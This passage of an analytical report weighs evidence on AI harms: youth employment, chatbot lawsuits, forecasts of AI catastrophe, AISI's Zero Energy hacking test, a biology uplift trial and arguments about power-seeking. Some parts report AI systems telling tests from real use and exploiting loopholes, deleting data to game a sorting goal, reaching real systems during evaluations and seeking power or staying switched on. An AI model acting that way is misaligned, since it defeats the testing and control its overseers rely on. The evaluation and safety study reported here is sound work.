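Researchers can measure changes in employment quite precisely, but they disagree about whether AI caused them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers and sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

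The 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, and there is no sign that they dismissed more. People who miss out this way can't identify a specific job they lost to AI, and neither can applicants whom a hiring tool marks down.

There are decent reasons to suspect that AI caused the gap. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which would be hard to explain by a general slump in those occupations. The losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

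The main difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education. Before adjustment, youth employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halves the relative fall to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and home working as well reduces it to 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7. The 95% range runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so it includes both the original estimate and no difference.

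Adjusting for education may not be right, however. AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job. If so, AI harms graduates because of what their education taught them, and adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers are trying to find. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave both readings open and call their results descriptive, not causal. They also report that exposed and unexposed jobs had followed different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. National surveys, they add, show a smaller gap than their payroll sample, which leans towards large firms.

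Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in total headcount. The French and American results conflict less than they seem to, because headcount can hold steady while hiring falls if fewer people leave, and American workers have been leaving their jobs less often too.

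Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else is holding it down, at least in Canada. AI probably accounts for some of the American gap, but nobody yet knows whether it accounts for most of it or a small part.

### Chatbots, self-harm and delusion

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading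 age-specific protections".

A complaint gives one side's account before any court has tested it. A state might also win on the first allegation, that OpenAI misled the public about safety, without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. A verdict against the company would then be weak evidence of how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. These people brought their distress to the chatbot, and the figures don't show whether it made them better or worse.

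It helps to work out how many tragedies one would expect if chatbots had no effect at all. The World Health Organization puts suicides at more than 720,000 a year, or about 9 for every 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world, the expected number of suicides among them would be

800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000 a year.

Some of those people would have talked to the chatbot about their plans, so we would expect to see a few dozen harrowing transcripts even if it were harmless. The same arithmetic doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe, though. If it raised the risk by just 1%, it would cause 720 extra deaths a year, which is far more than the number of lawsuits but far too few to show up in national statistics. A 1% reduction in risk would prevent as many deaths, but lawsuits would not reveal them.

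Case reports can trace how a particular person came to harm, which the statistics can't. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and arrived in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. Bromide is a known cause of psychosis and the doctors could measure it in his blood, so the evidence that it caused his symptoms is strong. The evidence for ChatGPT's role is weaker, because the doctors never saw his conversation with it. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it suggested bromide, which makes his account believable but doesn't confirm it.

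Delusions that grow out of long conversations are harder to attribute to a chatbot, because no blood test can identify the cause. Someone who is becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot more, so heavy use may be a symptom of the illness rather than its cause. A full transcript would at least show whether the false belief came first. To learn how often chatbots make people worse, researchers would have to compare similar users and non-users over time. They would also have to work fast, since companies replace their models every few months and a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

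### Ranking the five

| Case | Did harm occur? | Is its size known? | Did AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Very likely | For unequal scores, but not for lost health | Yes, with a tested mechanism |
| Dutch benefits | Certain | For families, but not for the model's share | In part; the law and officials did more |
| COMPAS | Likely | For wrong ratings in one county, but not for extra detention | Disputed, and judges make the decisions |
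| Young workers | Probable | For the gap, but not for AI's share | Unsettled |
| Chatbots | Very likely in some cases | No | Plausible case by case |

The table runs from the strongest evidence overall to the weakest. If the only question were whether people suffered, the Dutch case would come first and the chatbots would rank above the young workers, because a poisoned man is surer evidence of injury than a gap between two employment trends. The health-care study ranks first overall because it is the only one in which researchers found the mechanism, had it confirmed by the manufacturer, and then largely removed it. COMPAS ranks above the employment data because its error rates held up after a serious correction, while the employment gap shrinks by half after one reasonable adjustment.

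None of the five studies would let a fund estimate lives saved as precisely as Programme A's range of 80 to 120. The health-care study comes closest, but a fund using it would still have to estimate how many deaths result when sick patients miss a place in a care programme. The chatbot evidence could improve fastest, because courts can order OpenAI to hand over complete conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case never had.

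## Where probabilities of AI catastrophe come from

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so almost every published probability of one comes from asking people for estimates. These estimates depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers, along with *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. The participants worked in teams, tried to persuade each other and revised their forecasts.

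Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for long-range questions. Participants also predict each other's forecasts, and they score better the closer they get. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians below. Here, a catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

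| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered, and they disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, according to AI as Normal Technology, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

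The choice of panel could determine how the hypothetical fund spends its money. The expected number of lives Programme C saves is 10,000 multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. That is 73 lives using the superforecasters' 0.73% by 2050, which is fewer than Programme A's 100, and 500 using the experts' 5%. These results are only illustrative, because the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is far above the 10 million deaths in the example.

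Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they were unlikely to face embarrassing feedback on such distant questions. Those most convinced of the danger from AI also expected other people's forecasts to be higher than they were. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI, in which the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

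The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts also dropped out before the end.

The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of people. The blogger titotal cites a test the institute ran on college graduates in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When the institute asked for a percentage, the graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Experts who have thought about the question for years would probably shift much less, but the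 test did not include them.

### A lower bar and a shorter horizon

The 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues report for AI systems with dangerous capabilities comes from a *Delphi study*, in which panel members answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The panel answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For dangerous capabilities, they put an average of 21.5 points on catastrophic. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

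They did this for two scenarios, one with no new safeguards and one in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

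With safeguards, the panel still put each of the 24 risks above 5%. Adding these percentages would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and the panel did not estimate that chance.

A fund can't treat the drop from 21.5% to 12% as the effect of any programme it could pay for, because Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the safeguards deliberately brief, and each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The largest reductions came in risks that started high and so had the most room to fall.

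The tournament's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about a sixtieth of the Delphi study's 21.5%. Much of that difference probably comes from how the questions defined catastrophe. The tournament's definition required roughly 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi study's required only a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already do that much damage every year.

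The tournament's forecasters could also allow for any protective measures they expected, which the scenario without new safeguards rules out. The tournament reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means, which a few high answers can pull up. If five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 50%, the median is 2% and the mean is nearly 12%. Nobody has a conversion factor to correct for all these differences, so comparing the two figures gives a funder almost no evidence about whether experts have become more worried.

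### Newer numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute reused the tournament's threshold in its May and June 2026 survey, which allows a fairer comparison. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly, so that by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1% and 10%.

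In 2022, experts put the probability of catastrophe at 12% by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. Four years of major advances therefore don't seem to have raised the long-range estimates at this threshold, although the two panels differ. The forecast for 2030 under rapid progress, however, is higher than the 0.35% from 2022.

To get a single probability from the 2026 survey, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would combine the survey's 1% and 5% for 2050 like this:

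0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%.

Individual estimates get far more publicity. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%, describing this as what "I personally think". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, rightly objects that a percentage makes the claim sound more scientific than it is. But she changes his "within the next decade" to "by 2030", six years too early, which shows how easily an estimate's timeframe can be altered when it is repeated. Surveys of attitudes don't provide probabilities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, covers one in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development, a view a researcher could hold whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 30%.

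### The case against using such numbers

In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these estimates is reliable enough to guide policy. They say that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

People usually justify a probability by how often similar events have happened. For extinction by AI, they have tried to find a reference class in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

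Scientists can use a good theory to estimate the probability of an event nobody has seen, such as an asteroid strike big enough to threaten humanity. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how much rarer the large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable model for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation a brain does, but even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control that AI.

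Although AI catastrophe has no precedent, Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that the steps leading to it do, so a forecaster could estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. He gives no figures. For the arrival of AI more capable than people, he cites chess, exams and other areas where machines already do better. For misalignment, he cites a system that its makers trained to sort data quickly and that deleted the data instead. For extinction, he cites the many species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out.

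The philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced a well-known estimate of this kind, whose steps Hadshar lists. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems become possible and affordable by 2070, 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% that some of them then seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as $1 trillion in losses. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so

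0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14%.

Laying out the steps lets a critic say exactly which one is wrong. The answer is still imprecise, because errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the four inputs were 1.5 times its true value, the true figure would be under 3%. Multiplication can also make the answer too low. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance at each of six stages. titotal suggests that Silver overlooked how much success at one stage raised the chance of success at the next.

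Tokson's precedents also support some steps better than others. There is plenty of evidence, including from direct tests, that AI systems do things their makers didn't intend, but the dodo's extinction is weak evidence about a danger that people are discussing in advance. His claim that a majority of AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more doesn't match the tournament's results, where the median AI expert gave 3% for extinction by 2100. Tokson also argues for regulating according to the worst outcome, which doesn't require multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

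### How long it takes to expose an overestimate

A forecaster without past cases or a theory can still appeal to a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record shows almost nothing about how well someone estimates very small probabilities.

Forecasters commonly use one of two scores. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so the best possible score is zero and the rest are negative. Suppose one person gives an event a chance of 1%, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their logarithmic scores are −0.01 and almost exactly 0, and their Brier scores are 0.0001 and almost exactly 0. The first person's probability may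 have been 10,000 times too high, but that would barely have worsened their score under either rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a different set of events. The true chances of these events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true chance. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster. How many forecasts would it take for F's record to have a 95% chance of looking better?

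Call the floor ε, so that ε = 0.01. It affects only one forecast in a hundred. On those, F's average advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Spread over all the forecasts, the advantage shrinks to about ε² and ε³, or 0.0001 and 0.000001. Luck also moves the scores, and with N forecasts it shifts the average by around √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out, luck has to be smaller than that advantage, which gives

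logarithmic score: N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts

Brier score: N ≈ 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating small risks. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same ones, they get identical scores on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out. Under the logarithmic score, F's true advantage is then about 0.000025 a question, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The number of forecasts for a 95% chance comes from

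1.645 × 0.005/√N = 0.000025, so N ≈ 108,000.

The Brier score requires slightly fewer questions. About a thousand are enough if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. An even simpler check is to see whether any of the events happen. If someone correctly gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens.

So researchers could detect habitual overestimation if they had forecasts of several hundred rare events. But the tournament had only 172 questions, and most were not about rare events. And a forecaster's record on coups or volcanic eruptions would be good evidence about their forecasts of AI catastrophe only if the same skill applied to both, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

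The scores may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think unsure forecasters will report the high end of their range. But someone evenly torn between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by answering 0.5%, which is also the right number for an expected-value calculation. Their worry about who becomes a forecaster is harder to answer. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to spend months forecasting it.

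### What the early results show

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's short-range questions to be resolved. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. For an AI system's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

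The rest of the results don't show that the experts were right about catastrophe too. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. How well people did on the short-range questions was unrelated to how worried they were about long-range risks. The institute had also found that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so those indicators will do little to settle who is right.

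The superforecasters expected AI to progress slowly, but this explains only part of why they put the risk of extinction so low. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement is evidently about what happens once such AI exists, and AI winning a mathematics medal is weak evidence about that.

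### If the numbers are unreliable

Forecasters can defend giving numbers without claiming that the numbers are accurate. "Serious" and "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and nobody can hold a writer to either word. A forecaster who gives a number can also say beforehand how much a particular event, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's network, would change it. If the event happens, everyone can see whether the forecaster changes the number by that much. This accountability helps most with forecasts of events a few years away. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts and object only to using extinction probabilities in public policy.

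Their argument does not show that the risk is low, because an estimate of 0.01% would be as unjustified as one of 10%. A reader commenting under the essay reasonably asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They partly answer this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, but that principle does not reduce the uncertainty about how large the risk is.

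Another commenter raised a problem that matters more to a fund, which is that AI risk has no baseline without safety work. Estimates of asteroid risk usually leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, so people can see what deflection would achieve. AI companies, however, work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful, so a forecast of 5% might assume a great deal of safety work or very little. A fund that doesn't know which can't tell how much its own money would add.

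### Scenarios and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different problem, which is that there may be AI disasters nobody has thought of. It proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The writers then revise the scenarios and add new ones, and the process repeats.

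The model is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal programme required insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb in central Atlanta released 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the wind carried it about 10 kilometres. The scenario specified the street corner and the wind speed.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who looks only at the past counts the first group and in effect sets the rest to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observed AI disasters cost $2 billion a year. The writers add a scenario that would cost $500 billion and has a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year, and another that would cost $20 trillion and has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The expected annual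 loss becomes

$2 billion + $0.5 billion + $2 billion = $4.5 billion.

Writing scenarios corrects the habit of treating whatever has never happened as impossible. It can also reduce exaggerated fears, because the writer has to say how the disaster unfolds and what could stop it, and a scenario that depends on ten unlikely events in a row should get a low probability. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the team that writes the scenarios independent of the team that estimates their probabilities, which should make it harder for a writer's enthusiasm to influence the estimate.

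It helps much less with estimating the probabilities. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to assume that the bomb had gone off, so the exercise is a precedent for estimating the damage but not the chance. Underwriters pricing the risk of an escaped AI system would have no more past cases to draw on than the tournament's forecasters had. In the example, if the true chance of the $20 trillion disaster were ten times lower or ten times higher than estimated, the expected loss would be $2.7 billion or $22.5 billion a year. Disasters that the writers never thought of would add an unknown amount to either figure.

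## What tests of AI systems reveal about catastrophic risk

Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, but researchers can already observe some of the steps that would have to come before one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace several paths to catastrophe and warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. Five steps make up most of the path to a disaster involving hacking or a biological weapon.

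| Link | What would have to happen | What people can observe beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system can do something dangerous, or help a person do it | A great deal, through tests |
| Access | A dangerous person can use the system, or the system itself has the tools to act | Refusal rates and the spread of downloadable models |
| Intent or malfunction | Someone wants mass harm, or the system pursues a goal its makers didn't intend | Lesser crimes and misbehaviour in tests |
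| Failure of defences | Nobody stops the attack in time | How well defences cope with present attacks |
| Scale of damage | The harm spreads until it kills a million people or does comparable damage | Very little, apart from smaller disasters |

Safeguards limit access to dangerous capabilities but don't fully prevent it. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting such help from Astra at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰), although OpenAI also monitors high-risk accounts. Refusals matter less for open-weight models, which people can download and modify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed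 the leading models at hacking by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured smaller gaps.

Real-world attacks also provide evidence about intent and defences. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. So some people will attack with AI, but very few criminals want to kill a million people, and most of these attackers probably want money or secrets.

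AI systems have also malfunctioned during tests. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

The scale of harm is the hardest link to observe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and in different circumstances, and may adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Someone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why rescue and adaptation would fail and why nobody would survive.

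### Two models against a hardened network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Zero Energy had no deliberate way in, unlike AISI's earlier test networks. Each model started without login details, on a computer that could reach the network. It had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research section.

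AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models devised and tested their own ideas and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. In April, AISI reported the first success on a much easier network, by a model that succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

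*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, the models might have done even better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

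GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its success rate on this network is probably above 78%, since a lower rate would produce twelve straight successes less than 5% of the time. But all the runs used one small network, so they don't show what share of other networks the model could compromise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation on real software and hardware. The success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

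The AISI result should make people nearly certain that a model can break into a small, well-secured network without human help when nobody is actively defending it. It should add less to their confidence that a model could break into a hospital or power grid with active defenders, because AISI didn't test that. Obtaining an administrator's password is also very far from causing a million deaths. The testers supplied both the access and the goal, so the result is no evidence about whether a model would get either on its own.

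AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second condition. Both conditions concern what a model can do, so the rating alone doesn't give the probability of catastrophe, which also depends on the other four links.

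### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do practical biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet only or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off.

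The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did somewhat better in other respects. For example, 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and both groups rated YouTube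 as their most helpful resource.

This trial also bears on capability, but it measures what beginners can do with a model's help rather than what a model can do alone. Its result should lower estimates of how much mid-2025 models helped untrained people. The trial did not test trained biologists, who might spot a model's mistakes and make better use of its good advice. Participants also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

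Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their own testing could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons. Those test results and a trial that finds no significant benefit can both be correct, particularly when the trial is small.

### How far a result should move an estimate

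A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update an estimate, convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

In the invented fund's example, the best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Suppose the advisers reached it by giving AI a 50% chance of having a hacking capability that the catastrophe requires, and a 2% chance that all the other links follow if it does. A model then passes a hard test. The advisers think this was 90% likely if AI has the capability and 5% likely if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The odds of the capability go from 1:1 to 18:1, or about 95%, and the chance of catastrophe becomes

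0.95 × 2% = 1.9%.

Very strong evidence about capability almost doubles the final probability. Even proof could only raise it to 2%, because the other links are as doubtful as before. Programme C's expected benefit would rise from 100 lives to about 190. That would break the tie with Programme A, but only if the fund still believes that its money cuts the risk by one part in a thousand.

People who are surprised by the result should update more. Suppose an adviser had reached the same 1% by giving the capability a 10% chance and the remaining links together 10%. The same test moves the odds of the capability from 1:9 to 18:9, or 67%, and the chance of catastrophe to 6.7%. So anyone who was relaxed about catastrophe mainly because they doubted that AI could hack should now be much more worried. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold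 for much longer, which suggests that the result surprised the people who built the test.

Both calculations assume that the probabilities of the other links stay the same, which may be wrong. The NCSC responded to the AISI result by urging organisations to reassess their defences, and if they do, the test will have made a successful attack less likely. If the result instead means that AI is advancing faster than defenders can adapt, the other links have become more likely too.

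The biology trial should change beliefs less than its headline suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a beginner's odds, and so a 64% chance of missing it. If AI made no difference, a null result was about 95% likely. The likelihood ratio for a doubling is therefore 0.64/0.95 = 0.67, which lowers its probability from 50% to 40% for someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely. Larger effects are less consistent with the data.

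That 40% applies to models from mid-2025. Suppose that, if those models fell short, there is an even chance that the models of late 2026 have since reached the same level. The probability for today's models is then

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 70%.

Without the trial, the same reasoning gives 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 75%. The result shifts the estimate by ten percentage points for the models tested, but by only five for their successors, and by less with each new generation. Failed hacking tests also become outdated. Anyone reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have been wrong about GPT-6 Astra. Successes remain useful evidence for longer because later models seldom lose a skill.

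Null results have another weakness when a model is tested alone. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A null result should be less reassuring the more likely this is.

### Whether capable systems would seek power

Neither experiment shows what a capable AI system would do if nobody gave it a harmful goal. This matters less for misuse, where a person supplies the intent, than for a takeover by AI itself. The case for takeover risk depends mostly on an argument called *instrumental convergence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that some things, such as resources and staying switched on, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The most important of these for a takeover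 is power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and that an agent can pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. He gives the example that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

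Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the argument a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simplified case, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one ending, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten endings is equally likely to be its favourite, it will stay on in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind and conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

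Thorstad replies that the same counting gives absurd results. Suppose the designers add a sealed room with 90 harmless endings, each with the agent counting sheep in a slightly different way. If 90 of the 100 endings are now in the room, the agent will probably go there and stay. Either this is right and the designers have an easy fix, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, and counting endings was a poor guide to whether it would resist being switched off. Training also doesn't pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her.

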